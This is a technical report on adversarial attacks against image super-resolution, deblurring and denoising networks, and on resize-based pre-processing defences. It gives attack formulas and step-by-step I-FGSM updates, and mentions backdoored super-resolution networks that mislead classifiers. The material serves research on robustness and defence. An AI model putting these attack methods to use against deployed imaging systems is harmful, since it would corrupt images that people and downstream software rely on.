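# Input pre-processing as a defence against adversarial examples in image restoration networks

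## What is a restoration network, and what is an adversarial example for one?

A restoration network is a neural network that takes a degraded image and outputs an improved one. An attacker can fill the output with streaks and false texture by changing the input very slightly, in a pattern computed for that particular network. The altered input, called an adversarial example, still looks normal to a person. Pre-processing defences try to disrupt the pattern before the image reaches the network, for instance by shrinking the image and enlarging it again. Evaluating these defences requires a precise definition of the attack and a way to measure the damage.

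### Restoration and the need to guess

Super-resolution produces a larger, more detailed image from a small one. A video streaming service can store small frames and enlarge them only when someone watches, a use that Ahn, Kang and Sohn considered in *Fast, Accurate, and Lightweight Super-Resolution with Cascading Residual Network* (2018). Deblurring sharpens a photograph blurred by a shaky hand, and denoising removes the grain that a phone camera produces in dim light. Weather removal clears rain, haze or snow from outdoor pictures, such as those from a car's camera. Bad weather obscures the view and makes pictures harder for software to interpret, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues note in *Joint multi-dimensional dynamic attention and transformer for general image restoration* (2024).

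In all these tasks, degradation destroys information, so many different sharp images could have produced the same degraded one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2018) note in *Image Super-Resolution Using Very Deep Residual Channel Attention Networks* that every low-resolution input in super-resolution has multiple solutions.

Many different sharp images can produce the same degraded one. Enlarging an image fourfold in each direction replaces every input pixel with a block of 16. Suppose the small image was made by averaging such blocks, and one of its pixels has the value 128, on a scale from 0 for black to 255 for white. The original block may have been flat grey, or it may have held fine stripes, with half its pixels at 28 and half at 228, which also average 128. That pixel alone is not enough to tell which. The surrounding pixels give hints, and the network has to fill in the rest from what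 it learned in training on many pairs of sharp and degraded images. *Restormer* (Zamir, Arora and colleagues, 2021) describes restoration as a problem that usually needs strong "priors", meaning built-in or learned expectations about what images look like.

If a restoration network is trained for low pixel error, it tends to produce something like an average of the plausible images, which looks smooth. If it is trained for realism, it has to produce one particular texture, which may make it less stable. *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (2023) argues that a deterministic restorer, which always gives the same output for the same input, should behave erratically and be sensitive to attack if its outputs look fully natural and agree perfectly with the inputs. A rough intuition is that the output must switch from one texture to another somewhere, and near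 that point a tiny change in the input can cause the switch.

Five networks recur in research on attacks and defences. *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) lists how many parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, each of the first four has.

- EDSR is a large super-resolution network with 43.1 million parameters. Lim, Son and colleagues presented it in *Enhanced Deep Residual Networks for Single Image Super-Resolution* (2017) and trained it for low pixel error.
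- RCAN, the 2018 network of Zhang and colleagues, is smaller (15.6 million) but much deeper, and it gives extra weight to internal features that carry fine detail.
- CARN, from Ahn and colleagues, has only 1.1 million parameters, which suits it to phones and streaming.
- ESRGAN (16.7 million) aims at realistic texture. Wang, Yu and colleagues trained it, in *ESRGAN* (2018), against a second network that learns to tell real images from generated ones.
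- Restormer, from Zamir and colleagues, does not enlarge images. Its versions remove rain, blur and noise.

### Attacking a network that outputs an image

Most research on adversarial examples has dealt with classifiers, which assign a label to an image. The attacker adds a perturbation $d$ to an image $x$ so that the classifier no longer outputs the correct label. The attack on a given image either succeeds or fails, so researchers can report a success rate.

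A restoration network has no label to flip. Choi and colleagues therefore gave the attacker a different goal in 2019, which later work has largely kept. Write $f(x)$ for the clean output, the image that the network produces from the unattacked input. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{d}\ \lVert f(x+d)-f(x)\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad |d_i|\le\varepsilon \ \text{ for every pixel value } i.$$

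The first expression is the distance between the attacked output and the clean output, calculated as the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding pixel values. The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. With a budget of 8, a pixel value of 100 can change to anything from 92 to 108. Papers that put pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 write the same budget as 8/255. The 2019 tests used budgets from 1 to 32, and 8 has become a common choice. Dai and Jiang still used it in *RefSR-Adv* (January 2026), an attack on super-resolution networks that take a second, high-resolution picture as a guide. To find $d$, attackers usually take many small steps that each increase the distance, as in the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM).

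The formula compares the attacked output with the clean output rather than with the ground truth, the high-quality image that the network tries to recover, because someone attacking a system in use does not have the ground truth, as Dai and Jiang point out, but can run the network on the original input. The distance therefore measures how much the attack changes the output, not how good the output is, so a network that returned the same image for every input would be perfectly robust by this definition.

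Damage to a restored image is also a matter of degree. In *Deep Image Destruction* (2021), a study of 16 networks for five tasks, Choi, Zhang and colleagues observed that the success rates used for classifiers do not carry over directly. They compared the change in the input with the change in the output. As a control, they added random noise within a budget of 8, which degraded inputs and outputs by similar amounts. Deliberate perturbations under the same budget degraded the outputs of most networks far more, so the harm depends on the pattern of the change as well as its size.

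A simple sharpening filter shows how a faint pattern can cause a large change in the output. The filter multiplies each pixel by five and subtracts its four direct neighbours. A flat area passes through unchanged, since five minus four is one. Suppose an attacker adds a chessboard pattern to the image, raising every second pixel by 8 and lowering the others by 8. Each output pixel then changes by 5 × 8 + 4 × 8 = 72, nine times the budget. With a filter that averages the same five pixels, the change is less than 5. Restoration networks are far more complicated than either filter, but Choi and colleagues gave a similar explanation in 2021: networks that recover missing detail also amplify the perturbation, whereas denoisers learn to remove whatever does not belong to the picture.

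The denoiser DnCNN resisted well in their tests, but this does not show that it is immune. *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration* (March 2026) reports large output errors for both DnCNN and Restormer under gradient-based perturbations. However, it uses a stricter comparison, a denoiser whose design prevents it from enlarging differences between inputs. A network that passes on a perturbation at roughly its original strength does well compared with EDSR but poorly compared with that denoiser.

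### Measuring the damage

Nearly all the evidence comes in two scores, both of which compare one image with another. The first starts from the mean squared error (MSE). For images $a$ and $b$ with $N$ pixel values each,

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i-b_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{PSNR}=10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}.$$

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher PSNR means the image is closer to the reference. The root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the MSE, is easier to picture because it is in brightness levels. It roughly doubles when PSNR falls by 6 dB and grows tenfold when PSNR falls by 20 dB. Since a larger squared error always means a lower PSNR, an attacker who maximises the distance in the formula above also minimises the PSNR between the attacked and clean outputs.

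The second score, structural similarity (SSIM), compares small windows of the two images and averages the results. For one window,

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance (a measure of contrast), and $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance, which is high when the two images are light and dark in the same places. The constants, usually about 6.5 and 58.5, prevent division by values near zero. Identical images score 1.

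Two distortions with the same PSNR can have different SSIM scores. In a medium-grey window with a gentle texture that varies by about 10 levels, brightening every pixel by 10 levels gives a PSNR of 28.1 dB and an SSIM of 0.997. Adding random noise with a root-mean-square size of 10 levels gives the same PSNR but an SSIM of about 0.72, because the noise disturbs the texture. Neither score fully matches human judgement, and neither measures robustness by itself.

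The choice of reference image also matters. In 2017, Lim and colleagues measured EDSR's quality by comparing its output with the ground truth. Choi and colleagues, who attacked EDSR two years later, compared the attacked input with the original input, and the attacked output with the clean output. Both papers used fourfold enlargement and Set5, a standard collection of five test images. The attack had a budget of 8.

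| Comparison on Set5 | PSNR | Root-mean-square error (0–255 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked input with original input | 41.37 dB | about 2.2 |
| EDSR's attacked output with its clean output | 17.05 dB | about 36 |
| EDSR's clean output with ground truth | 32.46 dB | about 6 |
| Bicubic enlargement with ground truth | 28.42 dB | about 10 |

The errors in the last column follow from the PSNR formula. They are approximate because each PSNR is an average over images and the two papers may differ in scoring details. The main result does not depend on these details: an input error of 2.2 levels became an output error of 36, about sixteen times larger.

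The attacker did not need the full budget at every pixel. Changing every value by exactly 8 would have given an input PSNR of 30.1 dB, and Choi and colleagues treat pairs of images above 30 dB as visually identical. The attacked output differed from the clean output by about six times EDSR's ordinary error against the ground truth, so it must also have been far from the ground truth.

Bicubic enlargement, in the last row, is the standard method without a neural network. It computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby ones. In normal use it is clearly worse than EDSR, but in the 2019 tests it was much more robust to attack, and its output was degraded no more than its input. Older methods may not always be safer, however. For the reconstruction of medical scans, *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (February 2026) finds that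 earlier studies tend to consider older methods safer but have not reached consensus.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and parameters, and can calculate how each input pixel affects the output. Research on attacking super-resolution networks has usually assumed this kind of attacker. Mohus and Li, whose review *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) covers literature up to August 2022, found three papers on such attacks, all white-box. Huang, Luo and colleagues (2025) object in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution* that attackers often lack this knowledge in practice. Their objection is fair for a company's private model, but less so for the networks in most experiments, because anyone can download their trained parameters.

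A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs, or prepare the perturbation on a different network and hope it also works on the target. *Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration* (November 2026) tests face restoration using only queries. The attack repeatedly makes small random changes to all the pixels, compares the outputs, and estimates which direction of change does the most harm.

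The meaning of "grey-box" varies. Mohus and Li use it for incomplete knowledge of the network. This report uses it for an attacker who knows the restoration network completely but does not know that a defence processes its input first, because that sense is more useful in work on pre-processing defences. If $g$ is the defence, such as shrinking and re-enlarging the image, the grey-box attacker computes a perturbation against $f(x)$, while the system runs $f(g(x))$.

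An adaptive attacker knows about $g$ and looks for the $d$ that moves $f(g(x+d))$ as far as possible from $f(g(x))$, with the same budget and the same restoration network. A perturbation computed for $f$ alone may fail merely because $g$ shifts or smooths it, and an attacker who includes $g$ in the calculation can allow for that.

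## How are super-resolution networks attacked?

Most attacks on super-resolution networks are versions of I-FGSM. Researchers first developed it for classifiers, and Choi and colleagues adapted it to super-resolution in 2019. A white-box attacker can compute a gradient, which shows how quickly raising each input pixel value would increase the distance between the attacked and clean outputs. The attacker changes every pixel value slightly in the direction that increases this distance, recomputes the gradient for the altered image, and repeats.

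### One update of I-FGSM

With $x$, $f$ and $\varepsilon$ as before, let $x_n$ be the attacked image after $n$ of $T$ steps. The quantity to increase, called the loss, is $L(x_n)=\lVert f(x_n)-f(x)\rVert_2$. One update has two lines:

$$\tilde{x}_{n+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,255]}\!\left(x_n+\frac{\varepsilon}{T}\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla L(x_n)\right),\qquad x_{n+1}=x+\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\!\left(\tilde{x}_{n+1}-x\right).$$

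Clipping replaces a number outside a range with the nearest end of the range. The first clip keeps every pixel value between black and white, and the second keeps each pixel's change from the original image within the budget.

The attacker uses only the sign of the gradient because the budget applies to each pixel value separately. If $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel value $i$, a small perturbation $d$ increases the loss by roughly $\sum_i g_i d_i$. When each $d_i$ can lie anywhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, this sum is largest if every $d_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$, and it then equals $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. Changing one pixel value doesn't limit how far the others can change, so the attacker changes even those that have little effect on the loss by the full $\varepsilon$. The approximation holds only close to the current image, so the attacker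 takes many small steps.

At the original image the loss is zero and the gradient gives no direction, so the attacker starts from a slightly altered copy. The example below assumes a random start within a budget of 8 brightness levels. With 50 steps, each step is 8/50 = 0.16 levels.

| Original value | Current value | Gradient | After the step | After both clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 103.00 | +0.90 | 103.16 | 103.16 |
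| 180 | 176.40 | −0.02 | 176.24 | 176.24 |
| 60 | 67.95 | +0.30 | 68.11 | 68.00 (budget) |
| 250 | 254.90 | +0.10 | 255.06 | 255.00 (white) |

The second value moves as far as the first, although its gradient is 45 times weaker.

If the attack starts at or very near the original image, the second clip rarely matters, because 50 steps of 0.16 add up to exactly 8. For the same reason, a pixel value changes by the full 8 only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. More steps usually do more damage. Dai and Jiang used projected gradient descent, which is closely related to I-FGSM, and lowered the output quality of the network DATSR by 5.6 dB with 10 steps, 10.6 dB with 50 and 12.0 dB with 100. The damage from any such attack is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could do with more steps.

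### Universal, masked, targeted and feature-based attacks

A universal attack uses one perturbation for all images. The attacker averages the loss over a collection of $K$ images,

$$F(d)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert f(x^k+d)-f(x^k)\rVert_2,$$

and updates $d$ with the same signed steps. The images must all have the same size, so Choi and colleagues cropped the centre of each. They computed a pattern for RCAN from the 100 images of BSD100, a standard test set, with a budget of only 4. It produced obvious artefacts in the outputs, and it also worked on images from another set, Set14, that had played no part in the calculation. The universal attack was slightly weaker than one tailored to each image and changed the inputs slightly more. But the attacker has to compute it only once, and can then add it to pictures they have never seen.

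The masked attack, which the 2019 paper calls a partial attack, shows how far damage spreads. The attacker changes only a central rectangle half as wide and half as high as the image, and the loss counts only the output outside that rectangle. The loss would stay at zero if the network treated each region independently. Damage spread outside the rectangle in all the networks, though it was much milder than under a full attack. ESRGAN did worst, with its PSNR in the untouched region falling below 30 dB in every test except the one with the smallest perturbation budget on the smallest test set.

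In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses another image $x^*$ and reduces the distance to its output instead of increasing the distance to the clean one:

$$\tilde{x}_{n+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,255]}\!\left(x_n-\frac{\varepsilon}{T}\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla\lVert f(x_n)-f(x^*)\rVert_2\right).$$

The researchers used two neighbouring frames of a test video and a budget of 16 to make the network 4PP-EUSR turn a man's open eyes into half-closed ones. In another example, ESRGAN turned the 87 on a score card into what observers read as 89. The target can also be a classifier's output. *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* describes an attack on GFPGAN, a face restoration network, using a modified I-FGSM with 100 steps. After the attack, a gender classifier that had labelled the restored faces "male" labelled them "female".

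The feature disruptive attack ignores the output and goes after the network's internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes on to the next. Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, designed it for classifiers. They had noticed that ordinary attacks change the label but leave much of the original image's information in the deeper layers. Their attack compares the activations of different channels at each position in a layer. It raises those that were below the average in the clean image and lowers those that were above it, by maximising

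$$\log\lVert\text{activations below the mean}\rVert_2-\log\lVert\text{activations above the mean}\rVert_2 .$$

Suppose four channels at one position have activations 0, 1, 2 and 9, with a mean of 3. The attacker tries to strengthen the first three and weaken the 9, which probably carries the most information about the image. If the values become 2, 3, 3 and 5, the expression rises from about −1.39 to −0.06.

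In *Adversarially Robust Deep Image Super-Resolution using Entropy Regularization*, a follow-up to the 2019 study, Choi, Zhang and colleagues tried this attack on six super-resolution networks. It produced unwanted textures, but I-FGSM lowered PSNR more. This is unsurprising because I-FGSM directly maximises the change in the output, while disrupting features changes the output indirectly. Huang and colleagues found a similar result in 2025 with a network called LIIF. At twofold enlargement, attacking its internal features reduced the output PSNR to 20.2 dB, while attacking its output colours reduced it to 17.9 dB.

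### Which networks are most vulnerable, and why

The 2019 study tested eight networks and bicubic interpolation, all enlarging images fourfold. Choi and colleagues used the original developers' trained parameters and three test sets of 5, 14 and 100 images. Every attack ran for 50 steps, at six budgets from 1 to 32. The table gives the PSNR between attacked and clean outputs on BSD100 at a budget of 8. In the last column, the attacker computed the perturbation on the small network CARN and fed the attacked image to the network named in the row.

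| Network | Parameters (millions) | Layers | GAN training | Attack on the network itself | Attack computed on CARN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESRGAN | 16.7 | 351 | yes | 9.57 dB | 15.24 dB |
| RRDB | 16.7 | 351 | no | 14.59 dB | 22.15 dB |
| 4PP-EUSR | 6.3 | 95 | yes | 15.02 dB | 21.45 dB |
| RCAN | 15.6 | 815 | no | 15.89 dB | 23.83 dB |
| EDSR | 43.1 | 69 | no | 16.14 dB | 24.12 dB |
| EDSR-baseline | 1.5 | 37 | no | 19.19 dB | 26.05 dB |
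| CARN | 1.1 | 34 | no | 19.40 dB | 19.40 dB |
| CARN-M | 0.3 | 43 | no | 26.66 dB | 33.51 dB |

The clearest comparison is between ESRGAN and RRDB, which have the same architecture, but only ESRGAN was trained against a second network ("GAN training" in the table). Under attack, ESRGAN's output was off by about 85 brightness levels (root-mean-square) and RRDB's by about 48. Choi and colleagues suggest that a network trained to produce sharp, natural texture treats a faint perturbation as the beginnings of texture and amplifies it into a strong pattern.

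A similar comparison from January 2026 partly supports this explanation. Dai and Jiang attacked two versions of each of four networks, one trained only for pixel accuracy and one trained for realism as well. Across three test sets, the realistic version of MASA lost 2.2 to 3.4 dB more under attack than the other version. The realistic versions of two other networks also lost more, but only by 0.1 to 1.4 dB, and that of the fourth, SSMTF, lost slightly less. Training for realism seems to make networks more vulnerable in general, but by very different amounts.

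Larger networks also tended to do worse. EDSR was 3 dB worse than its smaller version, EDSR-baseline, and CARN was 7 dB worse than the lightweight CARN-M. Neither depth nor the number of parameters can fully explain this. CARN-M has more layers than CARN, and EDSR has by far the most parameters but still did slightly better than RCAN and RRDB. The trend is rough because it comes from only eight networks, which differ in many ways at once.

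The masked attack suggests one reason why depth might matter. A convolutional layer computes each value from a small neighbourhood, typically three by three, so each layer can spread a disturbance one pixel further in every direction. Dozens of layers can spread it across much of a small test image, and each can also strengthen it. Other designs are vulnerable too. Restormer combines convolution with attention, which weighs features against one another, and Grabinski (2023), in *On the unreasonable vulnerability of transformers for image restoration*, found it highly susceptible when it removed blur.

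Another cause is that these networks respond strongly to edges, where an image changes quickly from one pixel to the next. In their follow-up, Choi and colleagues examined the features of EDSR-baseline just before it enlarges the image and found that they were strongest along edges. A perturbation also changes quickly from pixel to pixel, and the network amplified it together with the edges.

Bicubic interpolation amplifies perturbations very little because its weights are fixed and small. In a common version, the absolute values of the weights behind each new pixel add up to at most about 1.56, so a perturbation with a budget of 8 can change no output pixel by more than 12.5 levels, compared with 72 for the sharpening filter described earlier. A trained network has no such simple limit, but its local sensitivity can be estimated. In 2019 Choi and colleagues calculated the sum of absolute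 gradients, $\sum_i|g_i|$, at 1,024 randomly altered copies of each image and kept the largest result. I-FGSM did more damage when this number was higher, both across networks and across images given to the same network. The ranking is therefore less likely to be an accident of one particular attack.

### Perturbations computed on another network

Perturbations often transfer: they also damage networks other than the one used to compute them. EDSR's PSNR fell to 16.14 dB under an attack computed on EDSR, and to 24.12 dB under one computed on CARN. The typical error was about 40 brightness levels in the first case and 16 in the second. The transferred attack was less than half as effective, but the damage was still clearly visible.

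Perturbations do not transfer equally well in both directions between networks. A perturbation computed on EDSR left CARN at 32.80 dB, above the 30 dB threshold for visually identical images. Perturbations from CARN and EDSR-baseline transferred best, and those from RCAN worst. Choi and colleagues think that RCAN recovers texture in its own way, so a perturbation that exploits it has little effect on other networks. Transfer also depends on the target network. ESRGAN fell below 19 dB under perturbations from each of the other seven networks, whereas CARN-M never fell below 33 dB under perturbations from another network.

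A small, freely available network may be enough to attack a larger private one, so keeping the parameters secret gives a pre-processing defence only partial protection.

### Attacking networks that enlarge by any factor

The networks in the 2019 study enlarge images by a fixed factor. Arbitrary-scale networks, such as LIIF, can enlarge an image by a factor of 2, 3.7 or 30 with the same parameters. They first convert the small image into a grid of features. A second, smaller network then takes a coordinate and the features near it, and computes the colour at that point. It does this 4 times per input pixel for a twofold enlargement and 900 times for a thirtyfold enlargement.

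The 2019 attack, I-FGSM, needs the complete output at every step, so its time and memory use grow with the square of the enlargement factor. When Huang and colleagues ran it on LIIF in their 2025 experiments, it exceeded the memory of a 48-gigabyte graphics card at eightfold enlargement on Set14. Where it did fit, it remained slightly stronger than their own method, reaching 16.37 dB against 16.62 dB at fourfold enlargement on BSD100.

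The scale-invariant attack SIAGT avoids computing the complete output. The attacker divides the image into as many blocks as the input has pixels and measures the change in colour at only four random coordinates in each block, so the number of points is the same for every enlargement factor. This works because neighbouring points depend on the same features, so a perturbation that changes the sampled points also changes those between them. Even with only about six points in a whole image, the attack reduced the output of LIIF to 26.6 dB.

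A second term in the loss is meant to help the perturbation transfer. If $c(p)$ is the colour that the network computes for the original image at point $p$, and $c'(p)$ the colour for the attacked image, the attacker maximises

$$\lVert c'(p)-c(p)\rVert_2+2\,\lVert c'(p+\Delta)-c'(p)\rVert_2 ,$$

with both distances taken over all the sampled points. The shift $\Delta$ is tiny and random. The second distance rewards abrupt changes between neighbouring points, on the theory that all super-resolution networks find fine detail hard to reconstruct.

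SIAGT also uses larger steps. Step $t$ has size $\varepsilon/t$, so the first step can use the whole budget and the second can use half. Over 50 steps these sizes add up to about 4.5 times the budget, so the second clip is now needed to keep the total change within it. At eightfold enlargement on BSD100, LIIF's output fell to 17.07 dB with shrinking steps but only to 22.87 dB with equal steps of $\varepsilon/T$. The 2019 study used equal steps, so its figures may understate how vulnerable the older networks are.

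The main results on BSD100 use a budget of 8. LTE and CiaoSR are later arbitrary-scale networks. LTE adds a component for fine texture, and CiaoSR weights nearby features by their similarity.

| Network | Attacked input with original | 2× output | 4× output | 8× output | 30× output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIIF | 38.36 dB | 17.85 dB | 16.62 dB | 17.07 dB | 17.75 dB |
| LTE | 38.49 dB | 18.25 dB | 17.14 dB | 18.37 dB | 20.42 dB |
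| CiaoSR | 32.80 dB | 12.97 dB | 12.35 dB | 12.58 dB | 12.89 dB |

The damage hardly changes as the enlargement factor rises above 2. Even when LIIF enlarged images by a factor of 1.01, which adds about one row and one column, the PSNR fell to 27.1 dB. The perturbation must therefore do most of its harm by affecting how the network reconstructs detail, not through the number of new pixels.

The attack was weaker when transferred to another network. At fourfold enlargement, a perturbation computed on LIIF left LTE at 24.88 dB, while one computed on LTE itself left it at 17.14 dB. The second term in the loss strengthened the attack for every pair among the five networks that Huang and colleagues compared, but by only 0.03 to 0.6 dB at this scale. The attack works only on networks that compute colours from coordinates, so it cannot replace I-FGSM for EDSR or ESRGAN.

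The researchers tested how the damage affects people and other software. Sixty survey participants had no clear preference between clean and attacked inputs, but chose the clean output over the attacked one in 84% of comparisons. A face detector scored 56% on small images, 77% after LIIF enlarged them, and 20% when LIIF enlarged small images containing a perturbation, which was worse than not using super-resolution at all.

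### Diffusion networks and other points of attack

Diffusion networks start from random noise and turn it into an image, usually over many steps, with the degraded input as a guide. I-FGSM is awkward to use on them because the attacker has to trace the gradient back through all the steps, and because the output varies from run to run even without an attack. Work from 2025 and 2026 still appears to include no white-box tests of diffusion-based super-resolution on ordinary photographs. Dai and Jiang, for example, left diffusion networks out because their random denoising differs so much from the fixed calculation in other networks.

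The closest evidence is for face images. *Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration* reports a query-only attack on 3,000 of them with a budget of about 2.5 levels. The researchers used the same random noise before and after the attack, and divided the size of the change in the output by the size of the change in the input. For DiffBIR, a diffusion network, this ratio averaged 0.96, so the typical perturbation did not grow, but the ratio reached 10.67 on the worst image. OSDFace, which needs only one diffusion step, averaged 5.83, compared with 3.60 for GFPGAN, which does not use diffusion. Diffusion alone therefore does not make a network robust. DiffBIR's low average is weak evidence of safety, because the attacker had only 40 queries per image to find a harmful change to nearly 800,000 pixel values.

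Some attacks alter the network instead of its input. Duba-Sullivan, Young and Reid (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution*, retrained super-resolution networks so that their outputs looked normal but misled a classifier. After they altered the network SwinIR, a classifier with five categories mistook 80% of war planes for tractor trailers, up from 4%, with no loss of image quality. With 20 categories the rate was only 26%, and PSNR dropped by more than 5 dB. Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features*, could usually recognise the outputs of such networks from their fine detail. When they trained the detector on two network types and tested it on a third, its accuracy was 97% for EDSR and 86% for SwinIR, but it missed every altered output of SRCNN, an early and much simpler network. *BadSR*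 (2025) describes a related attack that uses the training images to make the network respond to a hidden trigger. Shrinking or filtering the input cannot undo an attack like the one on SwinIR, because the input contains no perturbation to remove.

An attacker can also perturb the high-resolution picture that some networks use as a guide. The image to be enlarged is unchanged, so checking its digital signature does not reveal the attack. Dai and Jiang attacked the guide pictures of four such networks with a perturbation budget of 8 and compared the outputs with the ground truth. On the test set CUFED5, DATSR lost 10.6 dB and SSMTF 9.3 dB, but MASA lost only 5.0 dB and TTSR 3.6 dB. Random noise of similar strength reduced the scores of all four by at most 0.2 dB. Dai and Jiang attribute the difference between the networks to the fact that MASA and TTSR shrink the guide picture first, which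 smooths away much of the perturbation, while DATSR and SSMTF use it at full resolution. The four networks differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of shrinking.

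## How does shrinking and re-enlarging an input weaken a perturbation?

Shrinking an image replaces groups of neighbouring pixels with their averages. Changes that alternate up and down from one pixel to the next cancel out in these averages, and perturbations computed for super-resolution networks contain many such changes. Enlarging the image restores the number of pixels but not the differences that cancelled. Fine detail in the picture cancels in the same way, so the defence also blurs the image.

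### What survives and what is lost

Let $R$ stand for the whole operation of shrinking an image and restoring its size. Every pixel of the result is a weighted sum of input pixels, and the weights depend only on where those pixels are, not on how bright they are. Resizing is therefore linear, apart from small rounding errors:

$$R(x+d)=Rx+Rd.$$

The network now receives $Rx+Rd$ instead of $x+d$. Compared with the original image $x$, its input is off by

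$$R(x+d)-x=Rd-(x-Rx).$$

The first term, $Rd$, is the part of the perturbation that survives. The attacker influences only this term. The second, $x-Rx$, is the detail that the image has lost. This loss occurs on every image, so the defence lowers quality on unattacked images too. Ideally both terms would be small, but $R$ applies the same weights to the perturbation and the picture, so it weakens real texture as much as a perturbation with the same pattern.

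A row of four pixels is enough to show how shrinking and re-enlarging an input weakens a perturbation. Averaging each pair shrinks the row to two pixels, and writing each average twice restores its original length.

| Row | Original values | Pair averages | Restored row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine perturbation | +8, −8, +8, −8 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Coarse perturbation | +8, +8, −8, −8 | +8, −8 | +8, +8, −8, −8 |
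| Coarse perturbation, moved by one pixel | +8, −8, −8, +8 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Real detail | 100, 120, 100, 120 | 110, 110 | 110, 110, 110, 110 |

Averaging removes the fine perturbation but leaves the coarse one unchanged, although both use the full budget of 8 at every pixel. The coarse pattern also disappears if it starts one pixel later, because each averaged pair then contains one raised and one lowered value. Whether a pattern survives therefore depends on how it lines up with the averaged pairs as well as on how coarse it is.

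If the attacker adds the fine perturbation to the real detail, the row becomes 108, 112, 108, 112. Averaging turns every value into 110, as it does for the unattacked row. The attack fails completely, but the texture is lost too, and the network can only guess at what was there. If the attacker adds the coarse perturbation instead, the re-enlarged row is 118, 118, 102, 102, which has lost the texture but keeps the perturbation at full strength.

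### Shrinking by a single pixel

The version that researchers have tested on super-resolution shrinks the image by only one pixel and then restores its size. With linear interpolation, this blurs much of the image, because each new pixel is an average of the two nearest old ones, weighted by their closeness.

Take a long row with pixel values $p_0, p_1, p_2$ and so on, and shrink it by one pixel. The smaller row has to cover the same width, so its pixels sit slightly further apart than the original ones. At the left end the two rows line up. Further along, each new pixel lies a little further to the right of the old pixel with the same number: half a pixel in the middle of the row, and a full pixel at the right end. If $s$ is the relative position along the row, from 0 at the left to 1 at the right, new pixel $j$ lies a distance $s$ beyond old pixel $j$. Its value is

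$$q_j=(1-s)\,p_j+s\,p_{j+1}.$$

Enlarging the row again reverses the displacement. The position of old pixel $i$ now falls a distance $s$ short of small pixel $i$, so the restored value is

$$p'_i=s\,q_{i-1}+(1-s)\,q_i.$$

In a long row $s$ hardly changes from one pixel to the next, so the first formula can be inserted into the second with the same $s$:

$$p'_i=s(1-s)\,p_{i-1}+\big[1-2s(1-s)\big]\,p_i+s(1-s)\,p_{i+1}.$$

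Each restored pixel is a weighted average of the original pixel and its two neighbours, which is a blur. For the finest possible pattern, in which every neighbour has the opposite sign, both neighbours equal $-p_i$ and the formula reduces to

$$p'_i=\big[1-4s(1-s)\big]\,p_i=(1-2s)^2\,p_i.$$

The factor is 1 at both ends of the row and 0 in the middle. The table shows two perturbations of strength 8 from the left end to the middle. Beyond the middle, the values repeat in reverse.

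| Position $s$ | Weight of each neighbour | Fine pattern (+8, −8) | Coarse pattern (+8, +8, −8, −8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (end) | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 (centre) | 0.25 | 0 | 4.0 |

The coarse pattern now loses half its strength at the centre regardless of alignment, whereas pair averaging left it untouched in one alignment and erased it in the other. Real texture is affected in the same way, so the detail 100, 120, 100, 120 becomes a flat 110 in the middle of the row and is unchanged at the ends.

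The approximation suits the usual test images. Huang and colleagues report that the small BSD100 inputs average about 110 by 89 pixels, so $s$ changes by roughly 0.01 from one pixel to the next.

In an image, the blur acts along both rows and columns, and the factors for the two directions multiply. The blur is strongest in the centre and almost absent in the corners. Halfway along the top edge, the operation erases fine vertical stripes but leaves horizontal ones intact. The defence should therefore protect a network better in the centre of the image than in the corners, but the published results are averages over whole images and cannot confirm this.

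Averaging the squared factors over an image gives the overall effect. A chessboard perturbation of strength 8 keeps 1/25 of its mean square, so its root-mean-square size falls to 1.6. If the attacker instead changes each pixel by +8 or −8 independently at random, the squared weights average 8/15 in each direction. The perturbation then keeps about 28% of its mean square, and its size falls to 4.3. Averaging blocks of two by two pixels would reduce the same perturbation to 4.0. Shrinking the image by one pixel removes nearly as much random noise as halving its width and height, as long as the software uses linear interpolation.

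### Interpolation and anti-aliasing

Nearest-neighbour interpolation gives no such protection because it copies the closest pixel instead of averaging. Shrinking a row by one pixel deletes a single pixel near the middle, and enlarging the row again duplicates one of that pixel's neighbours. All the other pixels return to their original places with their values, and the perturbation in them, unchanged.

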